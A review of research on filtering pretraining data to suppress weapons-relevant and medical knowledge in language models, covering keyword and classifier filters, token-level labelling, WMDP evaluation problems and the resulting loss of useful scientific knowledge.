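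According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how training-data filters could also serve censors, keywords can more easily remove specific facts or historical events, while abstract ideas and viewpoints need a classifier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used keywords for a broad theme, text that depicts AI and other intelligent non-human entities in conflict with people. The researchers labelled 529 documents, found the theme in 230, and designed a list to catch all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the training data. The list met this target, but it also caught articles about software, ecology and military matters. Because the researchers tuned the list on those same 230 documents, its perfect recall on them doesn't show how well it would find the theme in others.

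### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

The reasoning behind two-stage filtering also applies after a model is released. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens conversations and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can raise more false alarms because it cannot trigger a refusal on its own. But this only works if the second classifier is more accurate on the text it receives, and Anthropic found in an earlier experiment on training data that a good test score did not guarantee this.

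In that experiment, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried five kinds of detector, some in more than one version, to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The method that took the least compute used a list of names that call for caution, such as names of substances or organisms, and measured how densely they occurred in a document. FastText, which took the next least, learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of adjacent words indicate harmful text. It takes almost no account of word order beyond those pairs.

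Another method, holdout loss, compares two language models. One is an ordinary model, and the other, the "canary", has seen a lot of harmful text. If the canary predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful text. For a document d, the comparison amounts to

score(d) = L_ordinary(d) − L_canary(d)

where L is the loss, and a high score suggests harm. The researchers made one canary by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents and another by putting such documents in a model's prompt.

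The remaining two kinds of detector were language models that judged documents against a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the constitution. The other was a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. FastText was orders of magnitude cheaper to run than this small model, which was much cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

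Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the detectors on, so they generated some. For the harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from a general knowledge test. For the harmful ones, a version of the same model that does not refuse harmful requests answered questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. The researchers left out the list of names because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

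Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so the small fine-tuned classifier scanned everything, and the researchers tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step. They then trained models on data filtered with and without this step. The fine-tuned classifier worked better alone, although the test scores had suggested the opposite. The model trained on data filtered with both classifiers scored slightly higher on weapons-related questions than the model trained without any filtering.

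Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, and a prompt may not be able to convey a subtle definition of harm, which the fine-tuned classifier could learn from examples. The first explanation seems particularly plausible because the test was easy. Its harmful and harmless documents were answers to two different sets of exam questions, so a classifier could separate them partly by subject. A real corpus has many borderline documents, such as a news story about a chemical attack or a paper on vaccine safety, and the test did not measure how either classifier would handle them.

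A second step that checks only flagged documents can return some of them to the training data, but it cannot catch dangerous documents that the first step missed. If it wrongly clears the documents that models learn the most from, the filter loses most of its effect. The small increase may also be partly due to chance, since even the unfiltered models scored less than nine points above random guessing.

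The researchers also tried using the list of names alongside the fine-tuned classifier, so that either could flag a document. A second detector used this way helps only if it catches documents the first one misses. Adding the list brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of what the list would have found.

Chen and colleagues read some of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that these were the kind they wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

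### Labelling single tokens

O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. kept or removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford argue that this is wasteful, because a dangerous passage can be a small part of a long and otherwise useful text. They measured the problem in the educational web pages on which they trained their models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Only about 23 percent of the documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents, but only half the tokens in these were medical, so half the text removed by such a filter would be text the developer wanted to keep.

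Labelling tokens is difficult because nobody has a large collection of text in which experts have marked every medical word. Rathi and Radford also had to decide what counted as medicine. They included virology, immunology and human physiology, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy, largely to match the topics on the medical exams they planned to use.

They got their labels from the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as references to health or research on one drug, so Rathi and Radford could label tokens without asking anyone to read them.

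The researchers had one of Anthropic's Claude models write a description of each of about 16,000 features. A second Claude model classified the descriptions as medical or not. After they threw out descriptions that matched their features poorly, 600 medical features remained.

The next step was to label a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. Requiring two features reduced mistakes, because a single general health feature might also respond to ordinary biochemistry.

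Finally, the program spread the labels to neighbouring tokens. It labelled a token medical if the token was next to one already labelled medical and had at least one active medical feature, and it repeated this until there were no more tokens to label. This was meant to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where the first two words are medical only because of the third.

Rathi and Radford used Gemma and the autoencoder to label tokens in a set of 128,000 documents, because running both over an entire pretraining corpus would have taken far too much compute. They then used 8.2 million of those tokens, half of them medical, to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run.

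The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" means one thing in a paper on influenza and another in a paper on computer security. Ordinary language models process text only from left to right, so the researchers trained two small models, one for each direction, and joined their internal representations of each token. They then fitted a linear probe to the joined representations. The probe multiplies each number in a token's representation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

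A version with two models of 61 million parameters each reached an F1 of 0.880 on a test set of web pages. ModernBERT-Large reached 0.812, although it is more than three times as large. Adding medical text to the small models' training made little difference, while using larger models helped more. The final version, which the researchers describe as having 224 million parameters, reached 0.894. These scores measure agreement with the labels from Gemma's features. Some of those labels are wrong, so a perfect score would not be desirable.

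Rathi and Radford describe the compute needed for filtering as a small fraction of that used in pretraining. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and processing a token without training takes about two. The final classifier would therefore add several percent to the compute needed to train their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, but less than 1 percent for a model ten times that size.

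A developer can use the token labels for loss masking or removal. Loss masking keeps the flagged tokens in the model's input as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford also checked whether a classifier with a better test score makes a better filter. They set each of their classifiers to flag exactly 20 percent of all tokens and trained models on the resulting data. The classifiers with better scores suppressed medical knowledge with less loss of other knowledge. Chen and colleagues had found that the classifier with the best score made a worse filter, but they had tested on synthetic answers. Rathi and Radford's test pages came from the same collection as the training data, which probably explains why their scores better predicted how well the filters worked.

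### How much do labelling errors matter?

Some classifiers will be worse than Rathi and Radford's, because the subject is harder or good labels are scarce. To see how much this would matter, they spoiled their own classifier's labels by flipping some at random, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. The classifier was right 89 percent of the time. After a flip, a label is correct only if it had been wrong before. If a is the original accuracy and r is the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

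1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters at several levels of label noise. Flipping 5 percent of the labels, for example, raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. Small increases in error made filtering much less effective when the labels had been good to begin with, but made less difference once the labels were already poor.

Random flips only roughly imitate real errors. They let through scattered words from every part of medicine, while a real classifier is likely to miss the same kind of text each time. If it failed to recognise one laboratory technique, nearly everything about that technique could stay in the training data, even if the average error rate was low. Glarou and Jaggi, who use a classifier both to filter text and to choose examples for suppressing a subject in training, list missed subdomains among the effects they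 have not tested.

A developer who cannot improve a classifier can still lower its threshold. The classifier then flags much more text and catches more of the dangerous text, but it also flags more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that large models could make up for much of the lost harmless text by learning from what remained, although the most aggressive filters reduced performance in every subject. They conclude that even bad classifiers can be good filters if the developer has enough computing power. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they lowered the threshold of their best classifier and did not test a poor one. Other researchers have looked for training methods that tolerate missing labels.

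Their results with rough labels are more encouraging. Instead of using detailed token labels, they had a Claude model label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at filtering. This could help with real weapons knowledge, because specialists can mark a document as dangerous much faster than they can label each word in it.

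In a related experiment, the researchers trained a weak classifier and used its labels to train a stronger one. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at the token level but did worse at the document level.

These methods still depend on a capable model. Rathi and Radford used Claude models to label training text for models far weaker than Claude. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling, and Rathi and Radford say it is an open question how much computing power good labels would require in that case.

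A classifier that looks for text about a subject can also miss passages that help a model learn it indirectly. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, demonstrates one way to find such text. Its developers fine-tuned a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data, using 130 million tokens, mostly from proxy papers on biology. They then estimated, for each token, whether it had raised or lowered the model's score on the stricter subset of WMDP biology questions. This is only about 0.02 percent of the number of tokens O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model, so the demonstration is far smaller than filtering a whole corpus would be. The estimates could, however, supply better labels for training a classifier that takes little compute to run.

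### Other languages, images and code

O'Brien and colleagues filtered an English web corpus with an English keyword list and a classifier trained only on English text. Some of their annealing data still contained translation exercises, and they suspect these caused classifier errors. For example, the classifier rejected a set of French exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. In a multilingual corpus, an English filter would also miss dangerous text like the non-English hits in the Apertus data.

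Translating the keyword list into other languages would help, but in a language such as Finnish a single noun can take dozens of forms, and a search for the dictionary form would miss most of them. Translating the corpus into English would mean running a translation model over all of it. A multilingual classifier is probably more practical, although some evidence suggests that one setting will not suit every language. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) studied filters that use a model's internal activity to find fine-tuning examples likely to weaken its refusals. The layers that carried useful signals only partly overlapped between languages. A filter that combined shared and language-specific layers consistently reduced harmful answers, but the paper warns that it may be biased in languages with little data. These filters targeted text that changes a model's behaviour,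 and it is not yet known whether technical knowledge follows the same pattern.

Dangerous material is harder to find in images than in text. A keyword search cannot detect the words in a scanned page or a labelled diagram, and the caption may not describe what the picture shows. A developer could extract printed words with text-recognition software and run them through the ordinary filter, but a drawing of a device may have hardly any words. O'Brien and colleagues trained only text models and list models that also handle images as future work.

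The danger in computer code often lies in what the program does, which its words may not reveal. A biology filter also works poorly on programming text. O'Brien and colleagues found that most of the documents their filters had removed from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless. One asked how to make commercial software harder to copy. Their classifier had also learned to let dangerous code through, because its training examples of what to keep included texts on offensive cybersecurity, which were not about biology. A developer worried about both biological weapons and cyberattacks would have to train a separate classifier for each, or one on labelled examples of both.

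## Does removing the material keep a model from learning the capability?

Language models learned much less about the filtered subject in three controlled experiments, although how much less depends heavily on the test. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford each trained some models on unfiltered data and others on filtered data, and kept the rest of the training as similar as they could, so any large difference between the models is probably due to the filter. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a commercial model, because companies rarely release an unfiltered version. The results here describe the models right after training, before anyone tried to restore the missing knowledge.

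### Biology facts in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data. They included an unusually large amount of science in the annealing data, 23 percent of which was academic papers, so that the unfiltered model would learn some of the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep out. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. That is cheap by industry standards but more than most academic groups can spend on one paper.

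The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents and 9 percent of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way, but in the annealing data it used a classifier to restore flagged documents that looked harmless, so it removed only about 5 percent there. The two filters therefore differed only during annealing, the last eleventh of training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice so that every model received 550 billion tokens.

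The public WMDP biology test was a poor way to compare these models, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. To find out how many questions had this kind of flaw, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger open-weight models the four possible answers without the question. The models chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. One of them had a knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if they had been guessing independently.

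The researchers dropped the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust set. They also built a cloze test, in which the model is never shown the answers side by side. They computed the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This method doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the cloze test has 1,076 questions. Random guessing scores 25 percent on every version.

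| Filter | All questions | Robust set | Cloze test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weak | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% |

On the cloze test, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. With 1,076 questions, a model that guesses would typically score within 1.3 points of 25 percent, so even the weak filter's 26.8 percent is consistent with guessing. On the robust set, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, far too much to be luck. They may have kept some real knowledge, perhaps from general biology texts. They may also have used shortcuts that remained in the set because the researchers dropped a question only if all three larger models got it right, not just one or two.

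The scores do not show which filter is better. The weak filter did slightly better on the robust set and slightly worse on the cloze test, and both differences are small enough to be chance. Elsewhere in the paper, O'Brien and colleagues report robust scores for the same models, and those differ from these by less than one point.

Filtering lowered scores most on the questions that the researchers had dropped from the robust set. The unfiltered model got 73 percent of those right, compared with 49 percent for the model trained with the strong filter and 57 percent for the one trained with the weak filter. This suggests that some of the "shortcuts" required knowledge of biology. One dropped question asks what an enzyme does when influenza copies itself, and only one of the answers describes something that an influenza virus does. A model that has learned this can pick the right answer without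 seeing the question. The robust set is a stricter test, but it probably leaves out some questions that test real knowledge.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed practice questions, leaving the model less used to the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

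Another of their experiments gives more reason to be cautious about WMDP scores. They had an AI model rewrite the biology papers so that the facts were wrong, then added the results to the annealing data of a filtered model. This often raised the model's scores, when it should have lowered them. The researchers suspect that the false text made the model familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better. If so, familiarity with the language can add a few points to a WMDP score.

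Filtering suppressed the knowledge about as well as circuit breaking before any attempt to restore it. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. It worked slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze test. A company that only needs a model to do badly on these tests could therefore use circuit breaking instead of retraining from scratch. The main argument for filtering is that its effects last longer when someone alters the model.

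### How three points became a third

Chen and colleagues used a filter that covered more than biological weapons. They trained models in pairs and drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair were trained on the same number of examples without having to repeat any text. They describe the size of their models only as medium.

At the filter setting they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The researchers call this a reduction of 33 percent, although the difference is only 2.9 points. They got this figure by first subtracting the 25 percent that a model would get by guessing:

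(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable because a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that rate, so that was the largest drop filtering could have caused.

If a model has learned a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this estimate, an accuracy of 33.7 percent means the model has learned 11.6 percent of the answers, and 30.8 percent means it has learned 7.7 percent. The filter reduced the share learned by a third, but that share was only about one answer in nine without filtering.

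The percentage reduction is imprecise because it is calculated from such a small margin. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22 to 44 percent. They also tried several filter settings, and picking one partly for its score on a test tends to make that score better than it would be on new questions.

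The bigger problem is that the unfiltered model was weak. It scored well below the 46 percent that the longest-answer rule gets on the biology questions, so it had apparently not learned even that rule. The experiment shows that the classifier found text that matters for the test, but it can't show what the same filter would do to a model that scores 80 percent. Such a model might have learned many of the answers from ordinary textbooks that the filter leaves in, or it might have learned them from the weapons-related text, in which case filtering could lower its score much more.

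By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 50 percent of the margin over guessing on the robust set and 84 percent on the cloze test. The strong filter removed 42 percent on the robust set and all of it on the cloze test. Anthropic's study used different models, subjects and questions, so the apparent advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filters doesn't show that keyword lists work better than Anthropic's classifier.

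### Why removing tokens works better than removing documents

Rathi and Radford avoided the problem of weak models by removing medicine, which even small models can learn something about. They trained four series of models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters: one without a filter, one with document filtering, one with loss masking and one with token removal. They trained each model on roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of computing power for its size, which would be about 36 billion tokens for the largest by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

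To compare filtering tokens with filtering whole documents, they trained models of 521 million parameters and varied the strictness of each filter so that it removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. They then measured how well each model predicted medical and biology papers. When the two filters worsened prediction of medical papers by the same amount, the token filter worsened prediction of biology papers less.

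The reason is that many documents mix medicine with other subjects. One document in their data describes a water-saving way of growing vegetables and mentions in passing that it lowers the risk of E. coli and salmonella. A token filter can remove that phrase and keep the text about farming. About 37 percent of the documents were more than one tenth medical, but the document classifier flagged only 18 percent, so at least 19 percent passed the document filter with a substantial amount of medical text.

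Glarou and Jaggi trained their own models, with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and their results partly agree. They measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicted the correct answers to medical exam questions. Removing whole medical documents, up to 20 percent of all tokens, raised the loss by 1.2 to 1.4 compared with an unfiltered model. Token filtering raised it by 2.4 to 3.0, although it removed only 15 percent of the tokens in all but the largest model. Token filtering clearly reduced the models' medical knowledge more for each token removed.

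Token filtering also did more damage to biology. For both methods, the loss on medical answers rose about three or four times as much as the loss on biology answers, so token filtering seems stronger but not more selective. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the methods at the same level of damage to medicine. To do as much damage to medicine as the token filter, a document filter would have to remove many more documents that are mostly about other subjects, and its damage to biology might then rise faster.

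Rathi and Radford worried that loss on medical text would overstate how well token filtering works, because a model that never trained to produce the word "catheter" will predict it badly, however much it understands about medicine. So they also trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on 122,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects and general knowledge, then tested them on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing. The researchers could not run this test on their smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones were too weak.

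The researchers also trained the largest models to chat and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause. The model trained without medical documents also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria. The model trained with medical tokens masked gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with those tokens removed described botulism as a new kind of cell. Asked about the difference between a cold and Covid, all three filtered models discussed temperatures, apparently interpreting "cold" as cold weather.

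Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was correct, relevant and in fluent English. According to the paper's text, token filtering made correct answers ten times less frequent and made answers four times less relevant and coherent. The caption of the chart showing these scores instead gives drops of up to twenty times for correctness and three times for the other two. The caption may be describing whichever token method did worst, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. When few answers are correct, a small change in their number can change these ratios a lot. If the unfiltered model were right 40 percent of the time, a tenfold drop would mean 4 percent correct and a twentyfold drop would mean 2 percent.

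The grading was also lenient, because a true statement could count as correct even if it didn't answer the question. So the exact multiples are not very reliable, but the example answers leave little doubt that the models trained with token filtering were very bad at medicine.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that removing medical tokens caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in their largest model, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. To get this number, they first measured the filtered model's loss on medical text. They then estimated how little computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If the filtered model used compute C_f and the unfiltered one would need only C_b, then

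slowdown = C_f / C_b

A slowdown of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well after training with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

When developers scale up a model and its training text together, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size, so the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with 22 million. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 330 million parameters.

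The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to depend on extending the trend line to models smaller than any the researchers trained, which makes it less certain than the 30-fold figure.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how much work an attacker would have to do, because it compares two models trained from scratch. Someone who wants to add medical knowledge to a filtered model can start from everything else the model has already learned. Fine-tuning tests measure the attacker's work directly, and their estimates are much smaller.

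Filtering also works better when it starts early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that waiting until 40 percent of training was over made loss masking about ten times less effective by this measure. A developer that filters only the annealing data, because it is smaller and easier to check, would probably lose most of the benefit.

### How the gap can grow while filtered models improve

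The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, so Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering gets more effective with scale. Larger filtered models still had lower loss on medical text than smaller ones, but their loss fell more slowly with size than that of the unfiltered models.

A language model's loss often follows a power law, L = A × C^(−α), where C is the training compute, A is a constant, and the constant α sets how fast the loss falls. On medicine, the filtered models had a smaller exponent than the unfiltered ones, so their loss fell more slowly as compute increased. To illustrate with invented numbers, the unfiltered models might start at a loss of 4.0 with an exponent of 0.10, while the filtered ones start at 4.5 with an exponent of 0.05.

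| Relative compute | Loss without filter | Loss with filter | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 3.57 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 2.84 | 325 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger, but the filtered model still improves. The largest filtered model is also much better at the subject than the smallest unfiltered one. For safety, a model's absolute level of capability matters more than the slowdown. If a certain amount of virology knowledge is enough to help someone make a weapon, a large enough filtered model might reach it, even though an unfiltered model of the same size would have passed it much earlier.

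A slowdown can grow with model size even when the difference in loss stays the same, because large models need much more compute than small ones to lower their loss by the same amount. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, document filtering did about the same damage at every size, which corresponds to a larger multiple of compute for larger models. Their token filter did the most damage in the largest model, but they had also made it stricter for that model, so this is weak evidence that the damage grows with size.

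Nobody knows whether the trend continues in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each example will need more thorough filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests whether the trend extends to models of proteins.

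### What the rest of the data teaches

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) offer an explanation of why the gap widens. They withheld single skills from models of up to 7 billion parameters, including models trained on chess games, chemical formulas and web text. In most experiments they used a kind of loss masking, which left examples of the skill in the model's input.

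In chess, the withheld skill was getting out of check, which comes up on about 7 percent of boards. A 64-million-parameter model trained without replies to check put about half of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model. But when the researchers considered only legal replies, the model trained without them ranked the player's actual move first in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for the fully trained model and 30 percent for guessing.

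The model had therefore learned almost everything about choosing a good reply from the rest of the games, except that the reply had to get out of check. Models trained only on games without checks did nearly as well, so the model hadn't simply picked this up from reading the masked replies. If biology works the same way, a filter could remove a hazardous procedure and leave a model that understands most of the laboratory work around it.

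Marosi and Antal found a simple formula for what happens when some of the examples remain. Let f be the share of a skill's examples that the model trains on. Among models that are equally good at everything else,

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) is the odds that a fully trained model gets a position right, and odds(0) is the odds for a model that never trained on the skill. In their chess models, odds(0) was about 13 percent of odds(1) for the weaker ones and about 1.4 percent for the stronger ones. As the models got stronger, direct examples became more valuable relative to everything else, so models without them fell further behind fully trained ones.

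The formula also suggests why a leaky filter might matter more in a better model. If a filter misses 5 percent of the material, the filtered model's odds of being right can't be less than 5 percent of the fully trained model's odds. If the fully trained model is right 99 percent of the time, its odds are 99 to 1, so the filtered model's odds are at least 4.95 to 1, and it is right at least 83 percent of the time. In a weaker pair of models, where the fully trained model is right half the time, the same leak means only that the filtered model is right at least about 5 percent of the time.

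This calculation is only an illustration. The formula predicted results well for check in chess and fairly well for the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter model, but less accurately for several other skills unless the researchers fitted extra parameters. They didn't test it on anything like weapons knowledge. Still, the calculation gives a reason to doubt that a filter with 95 percent recall that worked on a small model will be good enough for a very capable one.

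The researchers also filtered Rust, a programming language, from the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving about 3 percent of the Rust material. The filtered model predicted Rust terms less accurately than an unfiltered one, so filtering still had an effect at this size. They also had their models complete 212 programming tasks and checked how many of the resulting programs compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid.

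These models are larger than Rathi and Radford's, but about the same size as those O'Brien and colleagues trained a year earlier, and far smaller than the best commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues also used less than a tenth as much pretraining text as the developers of Olmo 3, and they acknowledge that their models are not competitive with other open models of similar size.

### Do missing facts mean a missing ability?

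The Rust test is unusual because it required the model to perform a task. WMDP mostly tests knowledge of facts, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air between animals. A person who wants to make a weapon also needs to plan the work, carry it out and find out why any step fails. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may need to interpret images and use tools to help with all this, but they didn't test either ability.

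O'Brien and colleagues mention two kinds of test that come closer, harder exams that include images and exercises in which testers play attackers. None of the three filtering studies used either kind. O'Brien and colleagues' models can't process images, and the models in all three studies were probably too weak for the results to mean much.

A low score on factual questions is still useful evidence, because a model that doesn't know what each virus does will have trouble giving good advice from memory. But it may not need to rely on memory, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt. If a model can already plan experiments and read papers, missing facts may be only a small obstacle for a user with a search engine.

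The filters also target facts. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would find any text that makes a model better at medicine. The two kinds of text overlap a great deal, as the exam results show, but a model could learn to troubleshoot a failed experiment from harmless chemistry and biology that no weapons filter would remove. A filter could therefore greatly lower a model's WMDP score while leaving most of the practical ability in place.

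To find out, a developer would have to train two large models, one with the filter and one without, and give both a realistic practical test that the unfiltered one can pass. This would cost far more than the existing experiments, and the unfiltered model would be dangerous if anyone stole it. A company that already has such an unfiltered model would only need to train the filtered one, so the largest developers are in the best position to run the experiment.

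## What useful knowledge is lost?

Filtering may cause a model to lose useful knowledge that is close to the dangerous subject, such as ordinary virology. It may also leave the developer with less control over how the model behaves when users raise that subject, because a model that has never seen harmful material may be worse at recognising it.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

All three filtering studies used MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects from law to college biology, to test for lost knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the unfiltered model got 44.9 percent right, the model with the weak filter 44.8 percent and the model with the strong filter 43.2 percent. The strong filter therefore reduced the model's margin over guessing by about 9 percent.

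Some of that may be noise. Another model's filter used the classifier in both stages of training and so removed fewer documents than either of the other filters, yet that model scored 43.9 percent, below the model with the weak filter. On a separate test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model with the weak filter beat the unfiltered one by seven points, and knowing less virology is very unlikely to explain that gain.

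O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology exams, and describe the effects on general capabilities as minor. They left out the virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap too much with WMDP. That is reasonable for a test of unrelated biology, but a weapons filter is likely to do the most damage in those subjects.

The removed documents give a better idea of what the model missed. A small random sample of those removed by the weak filter includes a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a report on lung-transplant rejection in mice and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. The strong filter's keyword list includes "memory B cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". A medical student would need much of this material, but high-school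 biology questions would not reveal that it was missing.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, on MMLU as a whole, and on prose, code and mathematics. They found no significant drop on any of these at the setting that removed a third of the model's margin above guessing on weapons questions, although the mathematics results were noisy. But MMLU's four chemistry and biology exams have only about 750 questions in total, so chance alone can shift the gap between two models by about two points, which is a fifth of the margin for a model that scores ten points above guessing.

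Rathi and Radford found that their token filters slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. They also measured the models' loss on biology papers, but they removed medical words from the papers before testing, so that measure doesn't include any decline on the medical passages.

None of these tests measures the loss of useful knowledge within the filtered subject itself. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so their experiment succeeded when the models did no better than guessing on medical exams. With real dual-use knowledge, part of that drop would be a loss of useful knowledge. When a model fails a WMDP question, the failure counts in the filter's favor even if a gene therapist needs the answer.

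### Choosing a threshold

How much useful knowledge a model loses depends on the filter's threshold. As the developer lowers it, a larger share of each new batch of removed documents tends to be harmless, so the developer discards more useful text for each gain in safety. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main damage was to chemistry and biology.

A simple calculation connects the threshold to a developer's priorities. Suppose that leaving a dangerous document in the data does harm H, and removing a harmless one does harm B. If a document has probability p of being dangerous, the developer should remove it when

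pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B/(B + H)

O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 would be right if missing a dangerous document were about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. They did not derive the threshold this way, and the classifier's probabilities may be inaccurate, so the ratio only roughly indicates how strongly they preferred removing too much over too little.

### Can a filter be precise enough?

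Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes. In dual-use science, however, removing a broad field also removes more useful knowledge than a narrower filter would.

An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has said publicly that removing only very specific information about chemical and biological weapons from training data had a fairly small effect on what the company's models could do in these areas. By this account, broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. The company was not convinced that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to science, and it preferred to rely on classifiers that screen conversations.

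A researcher who had worked on the 6.9-billion-parameter biology models replied that this was too little evidence to settle the matter. The employee had not explained how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost through filtering, how carefully Anthropic had built the filters, or whether its tests resembled textbook questions or practical work. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field. The researcher's own team had added general biology documents as replacements, which made up for most of the loss in harmless knowledge.

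Both could be right. The published filters lowered fairly weak models' scores on factual questions, with little visible effect on college biology. Anthropic wanted to make much stronger models unhelpful to someone producing a weapon, which may require removing far more. None of the three studies separately measured the knowledge in between, such as the virology and chemistry that a doctoral student learns. A filter could remove most of that knowledge while sparing college biology.

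The researcher also argued that precision may matter less than it seems, because few legitimate users need the riskiest knowledge. A model with knowledge of biology up to about the first year of a doctorate might be enough for more than 99 percent of users, and the provider could offer registered biologists a version that includes the rest. The percentage is a guess. Counting users also understates the loss, since a few vaccine researchers can help millions of people who never use the model.

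If an imprecise filter removes papers on hepatitis B and antibiotic resistance, the loss affects doctors, nursing students and patients as well as scientists. Users of open-weight models may lose more than users of closed ones, because a developer can't restrict a less filtered version to vetted scientists once anyone can download it.

### What models learn from toxic text

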